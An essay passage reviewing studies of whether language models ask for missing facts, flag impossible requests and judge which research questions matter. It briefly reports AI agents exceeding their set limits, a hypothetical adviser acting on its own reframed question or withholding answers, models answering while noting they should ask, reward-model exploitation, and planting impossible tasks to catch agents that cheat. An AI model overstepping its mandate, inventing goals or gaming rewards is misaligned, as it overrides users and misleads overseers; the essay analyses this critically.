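| *Search program, 5 steps* | 80.6% | 27.2% | 100% | 100% |
| *Search program, 10 steps* | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

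The often-quoted figure of 40 to 50% for logic and planning applies only to the best models. These scores are well above chance, since a random guesser would need about six tries on a typical logic problem and 18 or 19 on a planning problem. They also depend on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score rose from 7.5% to 34.0% with a prompt to reason step by step.

The models' trouble with these logic problems does not seem to come from the logic itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve a completed version of each of the 1,150 problems, yet it chose the right question to ask for only 37.4% of them. Luck can't explain a perfect score on that many problems, though the score slightly overstates the model's ability, because the answers are yes or no and it needed to solve only one of several completed versions of each problem.

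Li, Kim and Wang also gave models a mix of complete and incomplete problems and let them answer "not sure". In planning, 41.8% of the problems lacked a needed fact, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "not sure" on less than 5% of them. Across models and problems, the ability to notice that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to identify which one (0.09 to 0.29, depending on the subject). People may likewise sense that something is wrong with a question and still ask about the wrong thing.

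### More than one missing fact

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to problems that lack up to four facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models handled the school equations so reliably, even with several facts missing, that the researchers had to write harder ones.

Logic problems remained difficult. The newer models mislabeled only 0.6% of the incomplete problems as complete, but a model that labeled every problem incomplete would do just as well on that measure. The newer models were much worse at estimating how much information was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

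When the models had to name the missing facts, none picked exactly the right two more than 40% of the time, or exactly the right three more than 20%. The test is strict, because a model fails if it names both missing facts and an extra one, but telling the models how many to name helped only a little. Stronger models released since GPT-5 may do better.

In another test, the models asked one question at a time. They were told that the initial facts were insufficient, so the test measured whether they could find the missing facts, but not whether they would have noticed that any were missing. Many models stopped asking too early. For 12 of 14 models, dialogues with an irrelevant first question and a relevant second one ended with enough information almost as often as dialogues that began well, within five percentage points. This comparison includes only dialogues that recovered on the second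 question, so it doesn't show how often models recover.

The order of questions can matter too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built problems from medical guidelines, where the right next examination depends on whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave worse final answers, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

The researchers measure separately whether a model has gathered enough information and whether its answer is right, because a model can guess well. On MediQ, an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60 to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone. Similarly, a doctor who always diagnosed the most common illness would often be right without taking a good history.

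### Requests that nobody can fulfil

Erziev's BSBench contains 40 requests that have no solution. Twenty-five are mathematical, and eight would break a law of nature, such as naming an object that can get from the Earth to the Sun in two seconds, a trip that takes light over eight minutes. The other seven are logically impossible or beyond current technology. A model passes only if its reply clearly states that the request is impossible, as judged by another language model.

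Erziev tested models from the first half of 2025, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and described all their failure rates as "visibly large". But the prompts push models towards failure by telling them to solve the task in one go, without clarification, and to end with a final answer. A model can still write "impossible" as its final answer, but a person given the same instructions by an employer might also feel obliged to hand in a solution.

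Some of the requests also have a sensible purpose. In one, a user wants help travelling from Mongolia to Kazakhstan without crossing more than one border. The two countries don't touch, so the request is impossible in Erziev's sense. But the traveller may just want to avoid getting a visa for Russia or China, and a direct flight would solve that problem. A model that suggested a direct flight without calling the request impossible would fail the test.

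Erziev also altered GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by replacing the correct option with "There is no correct answer", which is slightly paradoxical because choosing it is correct. Average scores fell by around 50%. In another version, he replaced the correct option with "This is a sample answer". On one of those questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out an answer, found that it matched none of the options, suspected an error in the question, and picked the closest option anyway.

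The impossible tasks could also help a supervisor check on an AI agent. An agent that claims to have completed one has either made a mistake or cheated, so the supervisor could slip a few into the agent's work.

### Models that notice and answer anyway

Huang, Qin and colleagues tested whether reasoning models ask for missing information by removing either a fact or the goal from existing mathematics problems. Removing the goal from one problem left only the statement that a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute. The researchers gave about 1,300 such problems to five models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

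When given only the problem, the models asked a question in about 26% of cases where a fact was missing and 16% where the goal was missing, averaged over the five models and the two sources of problems. When the prompt told them to ask if they needed to, both rates rose to about 50%.

The researchers then had a language model assess the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus in the cases where they hadn't asked. When a fact was missing, the models tried to fill the gap about three quarters of the time, for example by assuming a value. In about a fifth of cases, the model noted that it ought to ask but answered anyway, in one case after writing "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer". When the goal was missing, the models made one up in more than 90% of cases.

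Models also wasted effort when they failed to ask. Even when the prompt allowed questions, models that tried to solve a problem with a missing fact wrote 1.2 to 2.1 times as much working as they did on complete problems. When they asked, they usually wrote less than half as much.

DeepSeek R1 was one of the models tested in this study, but it also rewrote the problems, checked that they were incomplete, and judged whether replies contained a question when the prompt hadn't mentioned asking. People checked a sample of its rewrites. The scoring would also count a useful conditional answer, such as "Ten tiles for every 60 centimetres of width", as a failure to ask.

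### Training a model to ask

In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (July 2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained small models to request missing information. They removed one key quantity from each of a set of school mathematics problems and had another language model play the user. The simulated user had the original problem and supplied only what the small model asked for, and the small model then had to solve the problem.

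The researchers first trained the models on example dialogues and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns from the rewards they earn. A correct final answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. Models that almost never ask would rarely earn anything on incomplete problems, so they also scored requests. A request earned 0.5 on an incomplete problem, even if the final answer was wrong, and lost 0.5 on a complete one.

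These numbers set a price on asking. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten on complete problems, and eight times in ten on incomplete ones after asking. Suppose too that a needless request forfeits the point for a correct answer. If p is the chance that something is missing, asking beats answering when

p × (0.5 + 0.8) > (1 − p) × (0.9 + 0.5),

which means when p is above about 52%. With a heavier penalty for needless requests, the model would ask less.

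Training raised the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.15% to 73.98% on a test of 1,368 problems with a missing condition. Before training, it almost never asked for the missing information, although the prompt told it to ask when a problem was unanswerable. The larger Qwen3-8B rose from 44.9% to 83.1%, perhaps a more typical gain, and reached 85.5% with reinforcement learning alone.

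The models learned to ask for information more easily than they learned what to ask for. After training, the small model requested information on 97% of the incomplete problems but got only 74% right. On a version with irrelevant details added, it asked on 93% and got 41% right. In one problem, Axel has 50 silver pesos, and Anna has twice as many silver pesos as he does and 40 more gold ones than he does. How many pesos do they have together? Before training, the larger model asked whether gold pesos were worth the same as silver ones, learned that they weren't, and answered 150. After training, it asked how many gold pesos Axel had. He had 80, which makes the total 350.

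### Does it transfer?

Wang, Lin and colleagues' larger model improved from 17% to 56% accuracy on harder mathematics problems from another research group, or to 60% with reinforcement learning alone. Judging from the published percentages, there were probably only 52 of these problems. People had also made them by deleting a premise, so the result shows transfer to harder problems with the same fault.

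*When and What to Ask* (2026) provides better evidence on other faults. For this paper, Zhao, Fang and Cheng made two versions of exam questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, one with important details missing and one with confident false claims added. They trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model on missing details and another on false claims, then tested each on both faults.

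The copy trained only on questions with missing details corrected all the false claims before answering in 64% of cases, compared with 19% for the untrained model. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 44% to 63%. The copy trained only on questions with false claims obtained all the missing details in 81% of cases, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. So the models learned something more general than how to spot a deleted number.

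These results call for caution because a language model had inserted both kinds of fault, and the same judge model assigned the training rewards and the test scores. One of the trained models scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small model seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from practice at correcting false claims, so lenient marking or an overlap between training and test questions may have raised its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, scored 84% on the questions with false claims, higher than both trained models.

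QuestBench deliberately excludes ambiguity, and in all of these tests the repaired question is the one the asker should want answered. None of them includes a user like the clinic's manager, whose question was complete and clear but not worth much.

### The cost of asking too often

On ordinary school problems with nothing missing, the small model that Wang, Lin and colleagues trained made needless requests for information about 6% of the time, up from 0%. Most questions may be complete, so even this low rate could produce more needless requests than useful ones. If 50 out of every 1,000 questions lacked something, the trained model would make about 49 useful requests and 56 needless ones.

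Zhao and colleagues found a larger drawback. Their model trained on false claims asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of the dialogues about false claims. On a separate set of requests to AI agents, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the two trained models did so for only 62.5% and 50%. These percentages fit a set of just eight clear requests, so the true rates could be quite different. The drop is not surprising, though, because the reward takes off two points when a model answers before the final turn, and they describe building the training dialogues from faulty questions. A model trained that way has little chance to learn that some questions are fine as they are.

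Training can also favour asking about incomplete problems over solving complete ones. Huang, Qin and colleagues trained a model on examples of both, and it asked about roughly 78% of the problems with a missing fact. But it solved only 73% of the easier complete problems, while an official model built on the same base solved 98%. The official model had much more training of other kinds, so the comparison doesn't show that learning to ask caused the lower score. With long workings in the training examples, the model solved more complete problems but asked less often about incomplete ones.

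How many questions an assistant should ask depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. If a shopping assistant has a 5% chance of misreading an order for £200 of tiles that the shop won't take back, the expected loss is £10, and most people would rather spend ten seconds answering a question. For a film recommendation, the assistant should just guess. Some questions also take more effort or carry more risk than others, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, although they treat every question as equally burdensome. Asking a patient how long she has been in pain takes little effort and carries little risk, unlike an invasive test.

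### Who decides the question?

When a model receives a statement about a bicycle and makes up a goal, it has chosen the question for the user. This does little harm if the model says what it assumed, because the user can correct it. Otherwise, the user may mistake the answer for something they asked for.

Replacing a question can also help, as it would have at the clinic. Suppose the adviser is an AI system that has noticed why people are ringing. It could recommend five lines and add that texting patients their results might make the extra lines unnecessary. It could refuse to discuss lines until the manager looks into the calls. It could also start sending the texts itself, if it had access to the clinic's records.

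Only recommending a new question leaves the choice with the manager. She may have information that the system lacks. Perhaps the clinic tried texts last year and frightened several patients, or the doctors insist on giving bad news in person. She can turn down a proposed question in a sentence, but if the system acts on it, patients will have read their results before she hears about the change. Withholding the answer until she accepts a better question also overrides her, though it does less damage.

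An adviser can reasonably refuse to help someone work out how to cheat pensioners, whatever he thinks the real problem is. But refusing to act on a bad question is very different from replacing it with one's own question and acting on that.

KWBench gives models credit for looking past a request to the situation behind it, and Maloo suspects that training models to follow instructions makes them less likely to do this. If a developer weakened the habit of following instructions, the model might raise better questions, or it might pay less attention to what people want. To tell these apart, a test could have the user decline the model's proposed question and repeat the original request, which a good adviser would then answer as asked.

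In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond the tasks or limits set for them. The agents were not trying to help by improving a user's question, so these incidents show little about how often reframing goes wrong. But they show that limits on an agent's scope can fail in practice, which makes it more important for an agent to tell the user about a new question before pursuing it.

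How far an agent may go also depends on what the user has delegated. The clinic's manager asked how many lines she needed, so the system was free to answer and comment. If she had told it to do something about the phones, choosing between lines and texts would have been part of the job, although a careful agent would still check with her before sending anyone their test results.

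## Choosing which research questions to pursue

A scientist deciding what to study next usually has no target question like those CruxBench provides, and she may wait years to find out whether she chose well. Even so, researchers have studied how AI systems choose questions more directly in science than anywhere else, partly because several companies hope to automate research.

Research taste is judgment about which research questions and approaches are worth pursuing. In *TastyBench*, an update on the forum LessWrong, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) distinguish strategic from tactical taste. A chemist uses strategic taste when she decides to find out why a catalyst stops working, and tactical taste when she decides which impurity to test first. They think taste matters for automating AI research because computing power is scarce and a model that picks the right experiments makes better use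 of it.

Nobody can directly measure how valuable a research question is, so every assessment of research taste relies on a measurable proxy.

### Learning taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect after publication. They say a model has taste if it can tell which of two papers has more potential impact and can propose ideas with high potential impact. Other training methods need a program to check answers or people to rate them. Citations already provide a kind of judgment from other researchers, and Tong and colleagues call training on them reinforcement learning from community feedback.

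They began with 2.1 million papers published through 2024. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so they matched papers by field and period, pairing each paper with one that had significantly more or fewer citations. This produced 720,341 pairs in computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields.

They then trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. It reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The model answers the same question several times, and the training method weights each answer by comparing its reward r with the rewards of the others:

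(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose six of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely.

The last step is to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a widely cited paper and proposes a follow-up project. A proposal has no citations, so training uses Scientific Judge's judgments instead. Scientific Thinker writes several proposals for the same paper, and Scientific Judge compares every pair. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats two of the three others earns 0.67.

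Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on each pair of papers twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
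| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, and it beat Scientific Judge in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). Scientific Judge's overall lead of about 1.1 percentage points is too small to show that it is better, but it is impressive that a much smaller specialised model can perform about as well. Some of the other models' gains are less dramatic than they look. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its first score was far worse than guessing, which suggests that it had mostly been choosing by position. Part of its gain must have come from losing that habit.

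The evidence for Scientific Thinker is weaker. After training, its ideas beat those of the untrained model in 81.5% of comparisons, as judged by a majority vote of three language models. But when Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with the small model it was built from, before any citation training, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain came from training on a language model's judgments, and citations added less. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not fully reflect the ideas' potential.

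### Importance or popularity

A model could learn to predict citations by learning what is fashionable. To test simple versions of this worry, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic and published in the same quarter, and separately compared papers on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points in these comparisons, so Scientific Judge has learned more than which laboratories or broad subjects attract citations.

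Its success with reviewers' scores is the best sign that it learned something about quality, because reviewers usually judge a paper before the paper has collected many citations. Learning what becomes popular would explain its success with online attention at least as well.

In one published example, Scientific Judge compares a paper on a training algorithm with one on generating training data. It chooses the algorithm paper, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful while ways of producing data change quickly. That is sensible, since researchers often cite the methods they use. But a question can matter a great deal to people who never write papers. For example, a study of why patients call one clinic would get few citations, however much it helped.

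A new team also tends to add less by joining a question that others are already working on. Suppose that each team working on question A has a 30% chance of solving it, independently of the others, and that four teams are already at work. A fifth team would have about a 7% chance (0.7⁴ × 0.3) of being the only one to solve it. If question B is half as valuable and nobody is working on it, a team with the same 30% chance of solving it would, on average, add more than twice as much by choosing B. But the paper on A might well get more citations, because four other teams would have reason to cite it.

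This could matter more for AI systems than for people, because many researchers may consult the same few models. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that language models' ideas are less varied than those in human papers and cluster around particular kinds of opportunity. Tong and colleagues list recognising distinctive and diverse ideas as future work. They also note that some important papers get almost no citations at first, so early citations are a poor guide to their importance.

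Scientific Judge has a further advantage that a researcher choosing a question lacks. It reads abstracts, which usually report what the researchers found, so it partly judges finished work. Mahajan and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They started with 200 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models, and narrowed them to 38. They ranked these by citation velocity, which is the slope b in

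citations after t months = a + bt.

A language model then described the central idea of each paper without its results, and other models compared the descriptions in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue, which would gain citations fastest, or which had gained them fastest. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking only when it could read whole introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

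The missing results may not be the only reason for the contrast with Tong and colleagues' figures. All 38 papers dealt with one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations, so they were harder to tell apart than pairs chosen for a large difference. Thirty-eight papers are also too few to rule out a modest ability in the models. Mahajan and colleagues call citation velocity a flawed measure and point out that nobody has tested people on the task. They conclude that the models don't have superhuman taste, but don't claim that the models' taste is worse than a human's.

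Both projects also leave out most of the questions that researchers might regret pursuing. A study of published papers can't show whether a model would have steered someone away from a project that failed.

### What researchers did next

A commenter on *TastyBench* suggested another test, describing a subfield as it stood at some date, asking a model for a few research topics, and comparing them with what people later published. Mahajan and colleagues found this interesting but objected that the test treats actual trends as the best standard.

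Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *IdeaTaste*. They had AI agents, running on six language models, search the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents received only the name and definition of the area, while others received a topic, a map of the field, or access to other agents' proposals. The researchers then collected the papers that people published in each area between January and August 2026, from 1,136 on automated research to 5,188 on machine learning systems.

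They compared what the two groups cited and what they proposed. To compare proposals, a language model summarised each document under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model decided whether two documents agreed under each heading. Agreement on something that few papers share counts for more. If a share p of the human papers find a match under a heading, that heading has the weight

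−log₂ p.

Among papers on machine learning systems, 28.3% shared a problem with one of the papers they were compared with, and 4.0% shared an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach, so the overall score depends much more on how people tackle a question than on which question they choose.

The researchers used the agreement among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either measure. The table shows how often the machine learning systems papers had a match among the other papers, and among 300 proposals by agents with assigned topics.

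| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that language models have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on. In one of their cases, a 2026 paper and an agent both addressed the time that some language models lose fetching their many specialised parts, called experts, from storage. The paper proposes training the model to reuse recently fetched experts, while the agent proposed predicting which experts a prompt would need and fetching them early.

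The table only partly supports that conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched approaches at about 2.5% of the human rate and problems at only about 6%. Its proposals may have covered the right broad subjects, but they mostly addressed different questions from the ones people asked. The conclusion is more convincing if a "direction" is only a task combined with a type of method. Even then, automated research agents that could read one another's work covered only about half of the combinations in the human papers.

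The human level also reflects information the agents lacked. Their library ended in 2025, while someone publishing in August 2026 could respond to papers and AI models released since January. Researchers also meet at conferences and read one another's drafts, which makes their papers more alike. A fairer comparison would have had people write proposals from the same frozen library. Population size explains less of the gap, because generating up to seventeen times as many proposals brought only slow gains that levelled off.

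Proposals that match no human paper might be good ideas that people had overlooked, so Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. Unmatched proposals did especially badly on expected success, scoring 46.6 against 72.4 for unmatched papers.

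This counts against the idea that the agents had found many neglected opportunities. But the papers describe projects that people had already chosen and completed, while the proposals had not been filtered in this way. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, so the concealment largely failed and any prejudice against AI could have lowered the ratings. They made the same guess about 39% of the human papers.

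Agreement with the human papers was also a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings from reviewers. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had very few matches, but reviewers rated its proposals above the published papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. That may be luck, since each model produced about 16 proposals, but it is also what one would expect if a model sometimes proposed a good question that nobody else was asking.

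### Disagreeing with the authors

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) studies how models choose between two next steps for the same project. Eight models were given a summary of a paper's goal and results, then one direction from that paper's suggestions for future work and one from a similar paper. The test has 80 such pairs, based on 19 machine learning papers.

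Each model received every pair in both orders. It could choose the authors' direction both times (author alignment), choose the other direction both times (stable divergence), or change its answer when the order changed (unstable choice). Random guessing would produce 25% alignment, 25% stable divergence and 50% unstable choices.

The models agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs. They made a stable choice against the authors on 15.0% to 36.2%, and their choices were unstable on 12.5% to 28.7%. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models made the same stable choice against the authors, so the disagreements aren't just random noise in a single model.

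Trehan and Chopra deliberately avoid calling author alignment "accuracy". The rejected direction is a real suggestion from a related paper and might be the better one. Authors sometimes write these sections to admit a weakness before a reviewer points it out, and they may not intend to do the work. They also know things that the summary leaves out, such as what equipment they have and what they have already tried.

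Reasonable choices about what to research next can differ. One team built a system in which several AI agents help scientists, and it sent tasks to the right agent 90% of the time. The team recommended integrating the system more closely with scientific computing systems. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to make the agents more reliable over long tasks, noting that a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time if each step succeeded 90% of the time. When asked what the team would choose, the model switched to the team's answer, so it could apparently predict their preference without sharing it.

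This was not typical. Trehan and Chopra repeated the 169 cases of stable divergence with four different prompts, one of which asked the models to predict the authors' choice. The models kept between 67% and 80% of their earlier choices, depending on the prompt. When they changed, they mostly became inconsistent rather than adopting the authors' view.

Agreement with authors is a strange measure of taste. The authors' direction was closer in meaning to the project summary in 64 of the 80 pairs, so a program that always chose the closer option would score 80%, better than every model tested. In a pilot with ten people, participants chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers, or 61%. If people with some knowledge of the field reject the authors' direction about four times in ten, a model that does the same isn't obviously wrong.

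An unstable choice looks more like a fault, because the order of two options has nothing to do with their merits. But the model might have found them about equally good, in which case picking whichever came first does no harm. Trehan and Chopra asked for only one answer per ordering and didn't measure the models' confidence, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

Asking several experts also reduces the dependence on one team's opinion. For *TASTE*, a project of the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

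Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53%, where about 50% would be expected by chance. Discussing the judgments and removing the less confident ones raised it to 68%. Some of the initial disagreement came from misreading, and some from different views on whether a technique would work. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60%, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

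This standard is more careful than one team's suggestions, and it shows how much work it takes to get experts to agree about research. The filtering also removes the closest decisions, where a person with unusually good taste might stand out. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that was enough for a considered opinion.

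Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. This mistake is interesting in a test of taste because a proposal can answer its question well even if the question hardly matters.

### One researcher's taste

If experts disagree, an AI system could instead learn the preferences of the person who will do the research. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected 400 requests for research ideas that people had sent to the service Hypogenic AI, and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers and three language models, which Gu and colleagues also call researchers, rated all 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale from −2 to 2.

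For each of the five raters, they trained a reward model to predict that rater's scores. Then they trained a small language model to write ideas that the reward model would score highly. To keep impressive wording from raising the scores, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring. The system also subtracted points for unsupported claims, lack of novelty, poor feasibility, low significance, incoherence, bad formatting and excessive length.

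The reward models learned something about the researchers' preferences. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two ideas a PhD researcher preferred.

| Ratings used to train the reward model | Predicting PhD researcher 1 | Predicting PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
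| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own reward model did best, but the other researcher's was only two to five points behind, so most of what the reward models learned was common to both people. The gap between people and language models was much larger, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because the reward models trained on the language models' ratings also received a literature review for each request.

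Tong and colleagues relied on language models to judge whether Scientific Thinker's ideas were good. If those models' preferences predict real researchers' choices as poorly as Claude Haiku 4.5's did, an idea they rate highly may not appeal to anyone who would have to carry it out.

In the final test, the PhD researchers compared ideas from their personal models with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. They preferred the personal model's ideas in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 cases. Random choices would favor the personal models at least 36 times out of 60 about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. GPT-4.1 was also well behind the best models by then.

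Gu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5.6 Terra both as the researcher whose taste the system was learning and as the judge. The full system beat the version without the taste reward in 51 of 76 comparisons and the version without the quality checks in 69 of 76. Apart from the rewriting and limits on format and length, the version without quality checks was trained only to score well on Terra's reward model, yet Terra usually preferred the full system's ideas. The model trained without the checks probably learned to exploit errors in the reward model, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. Scientific Thinker's reward came only from Scientific Judge's comparisons, with no such quality checks.

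This study uses the researcher's own preference as its standard, so it can't measure whether the researcher has good taste. A personal model for someone who likes dull questions would suggest dull questions. Personal models may also be least helpful when a person most needs advice. The man with five job applications in five distant cities got a useful question from a friend who saw his problem differently.

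### Who sets the priorities at AI companies

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and the other studies above, models choose among questions as part of an experiment. AI companies have to decide how much to let models choose in practice. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that "People still set our research priorities". The company says people also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

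OpenAI reported at the same time that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. These can include tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher working under human supervision.

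It also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that begins with deciding what to work on. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Other categories grew over the following months, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total.

That fits the statement about priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence over decisions. An agent might write ten thousand lines of code for one experiment and a single paragraph recommending that the company drop a project, and the paragraph would barely affect these figures.

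In August 2026, Anthropic described a similar division of work in a report on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to make other models behave as intended. Anthropic's staff chose ten failures to fix, including deception, flattery of users, and compliance with prompts designed to bypass safety rules. Claude found methods that improved the test scores for all ten without reducing the models' other abilities.

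For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents working on the open problem of how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision reportedly outperformed human researchers.

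The agents had to work out which methods to try, so these results are striking for tactical taste. They show very little about strategic taste, because Anthropic had already decided which ten failures were worth fixing and how to measure them. In the same month, the best model in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with safety researchers on only 60% of the pairs. A model could plausibly be very good at improving a given measure and much worse at judging which proposal deserves the effort.

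Companies may also keep the choice of questions for people because it is hard to check. Anthropic's engineers said in interviews with the company that they tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, low-stakes, or boring. Most kept tasks that involved design or taste for themselves, though this boundary was shifting as the models improved. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, but a research director who accepts an agent's choice of project may not know for years whether it was a good one. Until then, she has little basis for trusting the agent with the next choice.

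OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main obstacle to faster progress. If agents make experiments much easier to run, a laboratory will have many more results to follow up, and the people who set priorities will need help sorting through them. They may ask an agent for ten possible projects and choose one, in which case the agent will have set the options, much as the clinic's manager did when she asked only about phone lines.

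To find out how far this had gone, a laboratory could record who first proposed each project it started, and how many alternatives people considered that no agent had suggested.
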